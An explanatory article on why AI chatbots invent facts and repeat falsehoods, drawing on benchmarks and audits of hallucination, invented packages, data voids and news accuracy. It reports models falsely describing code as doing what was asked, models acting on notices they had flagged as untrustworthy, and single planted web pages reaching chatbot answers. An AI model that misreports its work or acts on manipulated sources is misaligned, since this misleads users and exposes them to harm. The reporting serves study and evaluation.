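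In November 2025 the best model on the benchmark, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only slightly above 0, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), the testing company that runs it. On a 2026 leaderboard published before the company revised the test, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. The revision in October 2026 lowered most models' scores by removing questions that had become too easy. Even so, as of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 67.

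Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score of 67 means that it got about 12% wrong, and it abstained or gave a partial answer on the remaining 9% or so. The leaderboard also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model didn't get right. Claude Fable 5.2's rate is about 57%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on the current leaderboard, at about 4%. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that this was the lowest rate among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. Because Carbon met that threshold, a rate of 4.2% means it answered at most 2.3% of all questions wrongly. Claude Fable 5.2 had a higher net score, so Carbon must also have got fewer questions right than Fable.

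Which of the two misinforms people less depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty were nine points instead of one, Claude Fable 5.2 would drop to about −29, while Carbon would score at least 24. At three points, either could score higher. This arithmetic shows how the scoring works but doesn't predict actual scores, because Claude might well abstain more often if its instructions announced a heavier penalty.

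A model can get a low hallucination rate by answering very few questions. On the earlier leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, had the lowest rate at 1%, and a program that printed "I don't know" every time would score 0%. The net score, by contrast, can rise even as a model becomes more inclined to guess. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by 7 points on this test, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

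Newer models are not always more cautious. Anthropic found that, without access to documents, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained on factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

Published rates can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's stated hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% within a few hours on launch day. The figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI described the changes as fixes to give its best estimate of performance. They were about as large as the differences people often cite when comparing models.

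Developers have partly taken up the proposal to penalise wrong answers. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of an earlier Mythos model, describes three sets of factual questions that Anthropic scored by subtracting wrong answers from right ones. AA-Omniscience is also now one of nine tests in a widely used overall ranking, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. But OpenAI's paper also called for changing the scoring of existing mainstream tests, because one test that rewards caution may have little effect beside many that reward guessing.

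### When the request contains the invention

All of these tests use questions that have an answer. Kalai and Vempala also mention prompts that have none, such as "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named...". There are no such elves, so any list of names would be an invention based on the user's false premise.

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, studied this situation in programming. Programmers often use packages, ready-made code that they download by name from public registries such as npm for JavaScript. The researchers wrote 270 requests that nobody could fulfil. Some named a package that had never existed, and others asked for something mathematically impossible. They added 91 similar requests that could be fulfilled, and gave all 361 to 17 models whose weights anyone can download.

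The models invented something in response to 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. In most of the remaining cases they found a legitimate way to help, such as correcting a misspelled name. MiniMax-M3 invented things least often, on 23% of the requests, and CodeLlama 7B most often, on 90%. Another language model did most of the grading and agreed with human graders on 94% of a sample, so these figures are fairly reliable.

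The answers can be convincing. Asked about "dotenv-vault-lite", a package that does not exist, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an installation command, examples, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models treated the package as real when given the same request. MiniMax-M3 attributed another nonexistent package to Microsoft, and gpt-oss 120B, an OpenAI model, supported a false claim about processors with an invented quotation from an Intel manual. A programmer who runs such an installation command may install malicious code, because attackers can register package names that models tend to invent.

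Models were good at spotting requests that looked odd. They caught misspelled names of real packages 86% of the time, but they went along with correctly spelled names of fictitious npm packages 94% of the time. They also invented answers more often when asked for an example "for our internal docs" (64%) than when the request began "I'm learning" followed by the name of the programming language (43%). Presenting a task as routine work seems to make models treat its premise as settled.

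Larger models did better mainly on the mathematics. From the smallest group of models to the largest, the rate of invention fell from 84% to 32% on theoretical impossibilities, but only from 88% to 61% on plausible packages and features that did not exist. This fits the distinction between rules and arbitrary facts. A model can apply a theorem it has learned to new cases, but it can't work out from a general principle that nobody ever published "dotenv-vault-lite".

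Dasu and colleagues then compared how much the request and the model each contributed to the variation in outcomes. The request explained 34% and the model 15%. Much of the rest presumably came from particular combinations, where a request fooled one model but not another. These percentages depend on what the researchers chose to include, and a set of 270 equally plausible package names would have reduced the request's share. But the models ranged from 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so the model's small share is not due to a narrow selection. A published invention rate therefore depends partly on the questions used to test the model.

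The study also offers evidence on whether models act on signs that they don't know something. In 19% of the inventions, the model remarked that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, and then wrote the code anyway. The share was 29% for the three best models and 4% for the two oldest. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models first learn to notice a problem and only later learn to act on it. That would fit OpenAI's account, in which models have the information but training doesn't reward them enough for using it. The evidence is tentative, though, because the software's judgment of how a model had gone wrong matched the human graders' judgment in only 67% of the cases compared.

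### Invented citations and invented biographies

In 2023 a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting legal research that cited nonexistent cases. The lawyers had believed the cases were real, according to Kalai and Vempala. Voss reports that a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving invented citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 after submitting 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. The increase may partly reflect more lawyers using AI tools and more judges checking for invented citations.

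The theory of facts that appear only once does not easily explain why models invent citations. Kalai and Vempala point out that publications usually appear in many places, including other works' reference lists, catalogues and their authors' websites. Few should therefore be missing from the training text, and pretraining gives models no statistical reason to invent them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store every reference along with everything else they learn. A citation's format is also much easier to learn than its content, so a model that has lost the details can still produce convincing names, years and page numbers. The theory gives a minimum rate of invention for certain kinds of fact, and other causes can push the actual rate far above it.

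Chatbots invent plausible facts about people in much the same way. In tests from May 2025 reported in OpenAI's paper, three chatbots without web search gave wrong titles for Kalai's dissertation, along with convincing details. ChatGPT named a work on boosting and online algorithms, completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title and placed it at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave another, at MIT in 2007. The real dissertation is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, from Carnegie Mellon in 2001. ChatGPT's answer had the right university, a date only a year off and a topic close to Kalai's field, so a quick check against Kalai's web page would probably not have revealed the error unless the page gave the exact title.

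An invented dissertation does little harm, but a model could invent a job, illness or criminal conviction for someone in the same way. Most people appear in much less text than a published computer scientist does.

### Whether invention is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala argue that something can be done about invention, despite the title of their paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their bound applies to models calibrated to natural text, and post-training can move a model away from that calibration. OpenAI's paper gives a simple proof that invention is avoidable. A program that answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic and replies "I don't know" to everything else would never invent anything.

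That program would also be nearly useless, so it is a weaker counterexample than it seems. Other theorists have proved that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The practical question is how much of that range a model has to give up. For a chatbot that answers questions, some of the loss is harmless, because nobody needs it to be able to write every true sentence.

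OpenAI expects that models will never reach 100% accuracy, because some questions have no available answer and others are ambiguous. Better models will still be unable to answer some questions, but they can abstain instead of inventing answers.

### The price of abstaining

Many people would switch from a chatbot that abstained on half of all questions, but a model that abstains selectively mostly withholds answers that would have been wrong. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of the questions and got only two percentage points fewer right than o4-mini, which answered nearly all of them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abstaining, because these are different models, but it shows that a model can make far fewer errors than another and still get almost as many questions right.

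Needless refusals were also very rare in the code study, with only one among the 1,547 responses to possible requests, so those models had plenty of room to become more cautious. MiniMax-M3 never replied to 28 of its 361 requests because it used up its entire text allowance on reasoning. Twenty of those requests were impossible and eight were possible.

How confident a chatbot should be before it answers depends on the subject. A person trying to remember the name of a film may be glad of a guess that is 40% likely to be right, especially if the chatbot calls it a guess. For a drug dose, even 90% may be too low. OpenAI's paper acknowledges that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error causes, but calls this impractical because harm varies with the question and the user. It also notes that, besides answering or abstaining, a chatbot can leave out a doubtful detail, express uncertainty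 or ask what the person meant. A score that recognises only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions gives developers little reason to encourage these other responses.

### How far looking things up helps

Retrieval addresses the main cause of invented facts because it can supply facts that the training text lacked or that the model failed to retain. Studies cited in OpenAI's paper have found that it reduces hallucinations, and there is also a theoretical reason to expect this. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that a model must invent facts when it has a source document, because software can compare the output with the source and discard whatever doesn't match.

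Retrieval helps less when the search finds nothing. The model then has to rely on its memory again, and a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards a guess. Retrieval also does little to prevent mistakes in working out an answer, such as miscounting the letters in a word. Anthropic ran the factual tests described above without web search, so the scores show how a model performs from memory. People whose chatbots search the web may see fewer invented facts.

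Package names can be checked against a registry, which lists every package that exists, and Dasu and colleagues recommend doing so however large the model is. But a registry check would find nothing wrong in 18% of the inventions involving plausible packages and features, where the model wrote code that would run and then falsely described it as what the user had asked for. An invented name can also happen to match a real package. MiniMax-M2.7 recommended "pywfm" for reading files from an oscilloscope. A package of that name exists, but it dates from 2015 and does an unrelated kind of statistical modelling.

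## How models repeat falsehoods from their sources

Models are less likely to invent facts when they look things up, but the pages they find may be wrong. A model that relies on such a page repeats its falsehood, as Google's summary about microscopic bees did. Models also repeat false claims from their training text.

### Misconceptions learned in training

Many people believe that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis, and some of them write it online. Pretraining adjusts a model to predict that text, so the myth becomes a probable answer to a question about knuckles. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls this an "imitative falsehood", a false answer that is likely given the training text. The paper contrasts it with a failure to learn, as when GPT-3, a large OpenAI model of the time, was asked to multiply 1,241 by 123 and gave 14,812 instead of 152,643. A model that learns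 its training text better should get closer to the right product, but it may also repeat the myth more reliably.

"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" tested models on 817 questions about subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers first tried many of the questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access and about two minutes per question.

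Larger models generally gave less truthful answers. The largest model in one family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Empty answers like the first count as truthful, which raised the small models' scores somewhat. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which did not allow empty answers. When Lin and colleagues changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the form of the questions probably did not cause their worse results.

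That trend has since ended. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025) reports that the most capable models now often score highest on the test. Even models that have only been pretrained seem to improve with size, perhaps because larger models also learn from the many web pages that debunk popular myths. Chatbots still score well above pretrained models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training accounts for much of the improvement.

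These scores may overstate how well models avoid falsehoods. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a simple program that picks the true answer from a pair 69% of the time by looking only at the answers' style, without seeing the question. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. A model could therefore earn part of its score by favouring answers that sound like corrections. Developers may also have used these questions, or similar ones, to guide post-training. Models have improved on famous myths, but that is weak evidence of how they handle new rumours.

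### How a search brings in a false page

Suppose a news site misreads a politician's speech and reports that Wales has just introduced a charge of £9.90 per prescription item. Three other sites rewrite the story. That evening, the woman in Cardiff asks a chatbot whether she has to pay, and the software searches the web. The search engine ranks pages higher if they are recent and match the query closely, so it puts the four stories above an official page from last spring. The model receives passages from all five pages. The official page says prescriptions are free, but it could be out of date. A natural way to reconcile the passages is to answer, "Yes. Prescriptions in Wales used to be free, but you now pay £9.90 per item", with links to the news stories.

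The four stories all have the same origin, so together they are no stronger evidence than one. Suppose the charge is initially as likely to be real as not, and such a report is three times as likely to appear if the charge is real. One report raises the probability of a real charge to 75%. Four independent reports would raise it to almost 99%, but three copies of the first should leave it at 75%. Models don't do this calculation, and if a model's answer follows the majority of the passages, it treats copies as confirmation.

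In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, social media users claimed that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran, citing a screenshot from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, a report from the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, traced the rumour to ordinary flights by a Luxembourg airline. Both the airline and Flightradar24 confirmed that none of the airline's planes had entered Iranian airspace. By then the British newspaper The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au had carried the story. Six days after the claim first appeared, six of 11 chatbots repeated it as fact. The automated X account of Perplexity, an AI search company, cited "multiple credible reports". The chatbots had only what other people had published and could not email Flightradar24 to check the claim, as NewsGuard did.

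A question that assumes something false can make a model more likely to repeat falsehoods. If someone asks, "Why has Wales brought back prescription charges?", the search will favour pages that appear to explain the change. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested this with 100 questions based on false premises. Models often accepted the premise and then gathered material consistent with it. Gemini 3 Pro, which was best at detecting false premises, still accepted 20% of them, and GPT-5 accepted 64%.

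### Why thinly covered topics fill with falsehoods

A search engine returns the best matches it can find, even if they are poor. One false page has little influence on an answer when fifty accurate pages cover the topic, but it may be the whole basis for the answer when there are no accurate pages. Researchers call a topic with little or no reliable coverage a "data void".

*AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes how chatbots answered questions about a widely reported event and a new rumour. NewsGuard, where Sadeghi is an editor, asked leading chatbots about the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, which news organisations have covered extensively in many languages. All but DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity; DeepSeek gave the Chinese government's position. Several chatbots did much worse on a story from Russian state media about a Danish F-16 instructor, "Jepp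 Hansen", whom a Russian strike had supposedly killed in Ukraine. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. No journalist had reason to write that Hansen did not exist before the rumour began, so the first pages about him were false.

Some languages have more of these gaps than others. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) tested ten chatbots in seven languages for *AI Misinformation Monitor*. In Russian and Chinese, more than half of the responses either contained a false claim or gave no answer.

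Researchers disagree about how much of the problem propagandists cause. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested claims from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites, and found that chatbots repeated them a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit from the following month, put 13 questions to four chatbots repeatedly and found that 21 of 416 answers, or 5%, supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers cited Pravda sites, but only four of those used them to support the claim. Almost all the citations appeared in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers concluded that these gaps in coverage, known as data voids, explained the results better than a successful attempt to corrupt the models' training. They also criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, using obscure wordings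 and failing to separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

Their audit was small, and the two explanations overlap, since a propagandist can publish false pages on a topic precisely because nobody else covers it. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) showed in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* that a single page on such a topic can be enough to reach chatbots' answers. They published one page on each of 56 thinly covered topics, then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Material from their page, or a link to it, appeared in 31% of the tests. Citing or using material isn't always endorsing it, but the chatbots attached a warning to only about 27% of the material they cited or used. Sceptical questions helped only slightly. A reader might notice on an ordinary results page that every link leads to an unfamiliar blog, but this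 is harder to see in a fluent paragraph with a few citations.

### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard has the longest-running series of tests of this problem. In each audit, its staff take ten false claims that are spreading online and put each one to every chatbot in three wordings, for 30 responses per chatbot. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains the wordings. For the rumour about Wales, a neutral question would be "Has Wales brought back prescription charges?" A leading question would assume that it has and ask why. A malicious prompt would try to get round the model's safeguards, for instance by asking for a news article announcing the charges.

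| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025 and attributes the increase to live web search. Chatbots that used to decline questions about recent news now answer them, sometimes from unreliable pages. The table supports part of this account, but it also shows that chatbots debunked more claims in August 2025 than a year earlier. Both right and wrong answers had replaced refusals. Among the questions chatbots answered, the share with false answers rose from about 26% to 35%.

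Whether users were better off depends on how much harm a false answer does. If each wrong answer loses one point, the net score barely changes, from 33 to 30. If each loses three points, the score falls from −3 to −40.

The rates also vary widely from month to month. The false share rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, which is more than most chatbots are likely to change in a month. The choice of claims probably matters a great deal. June's ten claims included several about the war with Iran, during which accurate reporting was scarce. If NewsGuard had compared August 2024 with July 2025 instead, it would have reported a rise from 18% to 20% rather than a doubling.

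Results for individual chatbots rest on even fewer responses. In August 2025 Inflection's chatbot repeated false claims most often, at 57%, followed by Perplexity at 47%. Gemini was at 17% and Claude at 10%, a difference of only two responses out of 30. According to The Decoder, Perplexity had debunked every claim a year earlier. Its 47% is surprising because *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), which used 100 claims on topics prone to misinformation, found that Perplexity drew on more credible sources than GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Qwen Chat. The tests are too different to compare directly, but a chatbot could do well on one and badly on the other because credible outlets sometimes publish false stories, as the rumour about the cargo plane shows.

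The mix of prompts makes the overall rates hard to apply to ordinary users. Suppose a chatbot repeated false claims in response to 10% of neutral questions, 25% of leading ones and 70% of malicious prompts. Its overall rate would be 35%, but the rate for someone who asked a neutral question would be only 10%. The malicious prompts are still useful for showing how easily a propagandist could use a chatbot. Every question also concerns a false claim that is already circulating, so a rate of 35% doesn't mean that a third of all answers about the news are false. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells AI companies data for filtering out false claims.

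In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims at an overall rate of a little over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard tested the same chatbots on ten claims in May, but its public summary gives no overall rate.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

Search engines, a common alternative to chatbots, can also lead people to false pages. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares the two. NPR, the American public broadcaster, worked with NewsGuard on 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. They wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each story, and used no malicious prompts. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to four search engines and six chatbots with web access.

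The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots pointed out the false premise. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that chatbots failed to challenge the story at all in 12 of 180 responses, or about 7%. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood, which happened in 18 of 120 cases, or 15%.

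The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either, although they debunked most of the stories overall. NPR collected 62 of them. Google's summaries appeared for all but three questions and were mostly right. Microsoft Bing's appeared for fewer than half of the questions and failed on most of those, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" responses still contained useful context and links.

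The comparison with search engines uses a lenient standard for both. A results page passed if one relevant link avoided repeating the falsehood, even if a user would have clicked on a different one. A chatbot's response could avoid outright failure even if it corrected the story only near the end. Roughly a sixth of the chatbots' responses were muddled in this way. When NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point. The real source was a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation, so someone who read only the first two would have seen the false story attributed to a respectable source, without that caveat.

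If muddled responses count as failures, the chatbots in NPR's test failed about a quarter of the time, not far below the 28% NewsGuard found in January. NPR's conclusion is more positive largely because it compared the chatbots with search engines, which NewsGuard's audits don't do. But NPR left out malicious prompts, so the chatbots may have handled ordinary questions differently in the two tests even though the totals are similar.

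### Fake images and new rumours

NewsGuard can only test a claim after establishing that it is false, and by then corrections may already be online. From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before publishing their own article, then again afterwards. In an analysis published in August, Full Fact listed 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 in answers given before its article on the claim was published and six in answers given after.

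Many of the errors involved pictures. After a passenger was nearly sucked out of a window on a Ryanair flight, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all treated an AI-generated image of the window as real. Grok and a Gemini model did the same with a fake photograph linked to the burial of Iranian children. A year earlier, Full Fact had found a similar problem when it used Google Lens to search screenshots from misleading videos about wars and a plane crash (*Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information*).

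Only some of these errors are repeated falsehoods. Grok repeated a false caption that said an image of a traffic jam in Armenia showed people trying to leave Crimea. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed the same image at the Burning Man festival in Nevada, which looks more like an invention. In a clearer case of repetition, a Gemini model was asked about Prince William and the mayor of London. It correctly found no reports of a dispute between them, but added that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

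Grok wrongly denied that the political party Reform UK had said it would keep prescriptions free in Wales. A voter who relied on that answer could have worried about a charge that the party had said it would not introduce.

Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so we can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. OpenAI and Google both objected that the charity had used developer connections instead of the ordinary apps. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date, and OpenAI pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts, not the images themselves. These are reasonable objections to treating the results as typical. Google also retested the claims on the Gemini website and found that the chatbot consistently debunked them. This defence is weaker, because Google ran the test after Full Fact had contacted it, when the charity's corrections could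 already have been online.

### Why knowledge and calibration are not enough

Recent TruthfulQA results suggest that more knowledge helps models avoid old myths. It helps less with news, because older training text can't show whether a plane landed in Iran yesterday. General knowledge can make a claim look unlikely, but the cargo plane story was plausible, partly because of China's ties with Iran. Grok's account on X cited those ties in support of the rumour.

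Even a well-calibrated model can repeat falsehoods from its sources. If it is right in 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence, the wrong 5% may fall mostly on subjects where the available pages are false. A penalty of nine points for a wrong answer wouldn't prevent these errors, because answering at that confidence still raises the expected score. Penalties deter guesses about a stranger's birthday because no date looks probable, but four matching news stories can make a false answer look very probable.

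Asking the same question several times can expose an invented fact, but it is less useful when a chatbot is repeating a falsehood from a source. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, repeating questions changed the verdicts of three of the four chatbots in only 3–4% of comparisons, and Gemini's in 17%. Different chatbots also supported the same false claims. The researchers took this as evidence that the chatbots had not invented the claims, since separate models would seldom invent the same thing. Checking an answer with a second chatbot may therefore offer little protection if it finds the same pages.

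A model may use a source even after labelling it as doubtful. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models 196 false notices about things like payments and changed schedules. Each model first rated how credible a notice was, then was asked to act on it with simulated tools. The models carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of the cases they had rated untrustworthy, depending on the model. The user had asked for the action, so this partly measures obedience, and four of the five were fairly small open models. But the result shows that teaching a model to recognise unreliable text may not be enough to change what it does with that text.

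Warning the models in advance reduced harmful actions in four of the five. Gemini 3.6 Flash's rate of harmful actions on false notices fell from 29% to 7%, but the share of legitimate requests it completed also fell, from 89% to 48%. A chatbot that treated every recent news story as unreliable would likewise reject accurate information, because most recent news is true.

### Choosing sources and correcting the record

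The obvious remedy is to keep unreliable pages away from the model. NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in responses where Claude failed to debunk a story than in those where it succeeded. This is consistent with bad sources causing bad answers, although harder questions might also bring up more of these sources. Giving models good sources also seems to help. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that 15 models were unreliable on their own at judging more than 6,000 claims already rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, but did better when the researchers gave them selected evidence.

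Blocking known propaganda sites does not always keep their stories out of chatbots' answers. By May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing the Pravda network, but according to Sadeghi they still repeated its stories from other unreliable sites. The network mostly republishes material from elsewhere and keeps adding new web addresses. Limiting chatbots to a list of trusted outlets would exclude all of these sites, but it would have let through the Telegraph's story about the cargo plane. It would also exclude accurate reporting by small local sites, which may be the only coverage of a local event.

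A better rule would be to check how many independent sources support a claim and whether any of them could know whether it is true. If all the sources trace back to one report, the chatbot can tell the user. It can also abstain when a search finds nothing reliable. Microsoft did something similar after NPR's test, when Bing stopped showing AI summaries for the questions they had gotten wrong, but that only fixes questions somebody has already reported.

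Publishing a correction can help models reject a falsehood. All the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair image gave correct answers after Full Fact's article appeared. Abu-Fadel reports a study by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers in which models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had covered and 76% of those that none had covered. The corrections may not account for the whole difference, because fact-checkers may choose famous stories that models would reject anyway.

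Corrections also fail sometimes. Two Gemini models kept describing a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real after Full Fact had debunked it. Grok withdrew a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then denied that Mamdani was the mayor. A correction also comes too late for people who asked before it was published. The chatbots were still repeating the cargo plane rumour on its sixth day.

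In the Cardiff example, the official page is accurate but might not be enough to stop the rumour. It says that prescriptions are free but doesn't mention a new charge, so a search for news of the charge may rank it low. A dated page headed "Wales has not brought back prescription charges" would match the search, and the model could no longer reconcile the two accounts by treating the official one as out of date. Until someone publishes that page, the woman's best protection is to ask her pharmacy.

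## Errors inside mostly correct answers

Suppose there is no rumour about new charges, and a chatbot tells the woman in Cardiff, "No. Prescriptions are free in Wales. In England they cost £9.65 per item." The main point is right, but the English price is wrong, because it rose to £9.90 in 2024. The mistake wouldn't affect her in Wales, though in Bristol she would pay 25p more per item than she expected. A similar error in a voting deadline or a drug dose could do real harm.

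### What claim-by-claim scores hide

Testers can score a long answer by splitting it into claims, checking each against the evidence and reporting the share that are true. The answer above makes three claims: the woman doesn't have to pay, prescriptions are free in Wales, and an item costs £9.65 in England. Two of the three are true, so the answer scores 67%. This is fairer than marking the whole answer wrong, and it shows which claim needs correcting.

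A high score per claim is still compatible with errors in many answers. Suppose each answer contains 20 claims and each claim has a 98% chance of being true. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so one mistake doesn't make another more likely. The chance that an answer contains at least one error is then:

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33

A model could therefore get 98% of its claims right while a third of its answers contained an error. If it got 99% right, 18% of its answers would still contain one. To bring that down to 5%, it would have to get about 99.7% of its claims right.

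Errors often occur together in one answer, since a model that relies on an old page may copy several outdated details from it. If 98% of claims are correct, answers with 20 claims each contain 0.4 false claims on average. That average could mean that 40% of answers have one false claim each, that 10% have four, or that 2% are entirely false. Readers therefore can't work out from the 98% score alone how many answers contain errors.

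Scoring an answer by the percentage of its claims that are correct gives every claim the same weight. An answer about voting could make 19 correct statements about polling stations and postal ballots, get the registration deadline wrong and still score 95%, even though the deadline is what the voter most needs to know. Padding also raises the score. If one of an answer's ten claims is false, adding ten obvious truths raises its score from 90% to 95%. Leaving out a necessary step doesn't lower the score, because there is no claim to check.

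### How many answers contain an error

Several large studies count faulty answers instead of faulty claims. One is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 core questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", in 14 languages. They collected more than 3,000 answers, some to local questions, but the main results come from 2,709 answers to the core questions.

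The journalists rated each answer on its accuracy, sources, separation of fact from opinion, any slant it added to their reporting, and whether it gave enough context. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Sources were a significant problem in 31%, accuracy in 20% and context in 14%. Including lesser issues, 81% had some fault.

The 45% may include true answers, since an answer could count as having a significant issue just for lacking links. The accuracy figure of 20% is closer to the share of answers most people would call wrong, and it ranged only from 18% to 22% across the four chatbots. The reviewers may also have been strict, because they were judging how chatbots handled reporting by their own employers, broadcasters that want more control over its use.

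Forum AI, a company that tests chatbots, used a narrower definition. Its *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30% of answers contained at least one verifiable error, such as a wrong date, number or attribution. If each answer made 20 independent claims, about 98.2% of claims would be right. The 30% is approximate because AI judges marked the answers and agreed with a panel of experts only 86% of the time. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) gives Forum AI's figures for election questions. Nearly 36% of those answers contained a factual error, but 90% failed once bias and choice of sources also counted.

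*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, examines AI models' answers about voting in ten American states. In June 2026 the researchers asked six models 15 practical questions about each state, in English and in Spanish, with web search switched on. They had already compiled a full answer to each question from official sources. Of the 900 answers in English, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate in some other way.

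In its summary, ISD says that the outdated and inaccurate answers, 12% of the total, could mislead voters. It describes the incomplete answers more mildly, as lacking useful information. But the researchers' marking guide defines an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a voter being turned away. Counting those, the share of answers that could cause problems for voters is closer to 29%.

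The same models were good at rejecting false claims. When ISD asked leading questions about familiar controversies, such as alleged voting by noncitizens, the models refuted the claim in 91% of English answers and affirmed it in 1%. ISD thinks this is because fact-checkers have written a lot about past false claims. Few journalists write about the deadline for correcting a signature on a postal ballot, so models have less to draw on.

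The 29% covers only ten states, which ISD picked partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so it is not an estimate for the whole country. ISD asked each question only once and reached five of the six models through developer connections instead of the apps that voters use.

### Outdated facts

A model's training text stops at a cut-off date, so the model learns nothing from it about later changes. Even a change shortly before the cut-off may have little effect, because old pages greatly outnumber new ones. Web pages described Francis as the current pope for twelve years. He died on 21 April 2025, and Leo XIV became pope in May. In the last days of that month, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster in the EBU study that Francis was still pope.

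Copilot called Francis the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. The date may have come from the Wikipedia article about Francis that the answer linked to, while the phrase "the current pope is Francis" matched years of training text. Access to the new fact was evidently not enough to stop the model from repeating the old one.

AI systems that search the web can still give outdated answers, because old pages stay online and many don't make their age obvious. When asked whether people should worry about bird flu, Copilot replied that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Its source was a BBC article from 2006. The article was presumably accurate when it was published, so anyone who checked the answer against it would find nothing wrong.

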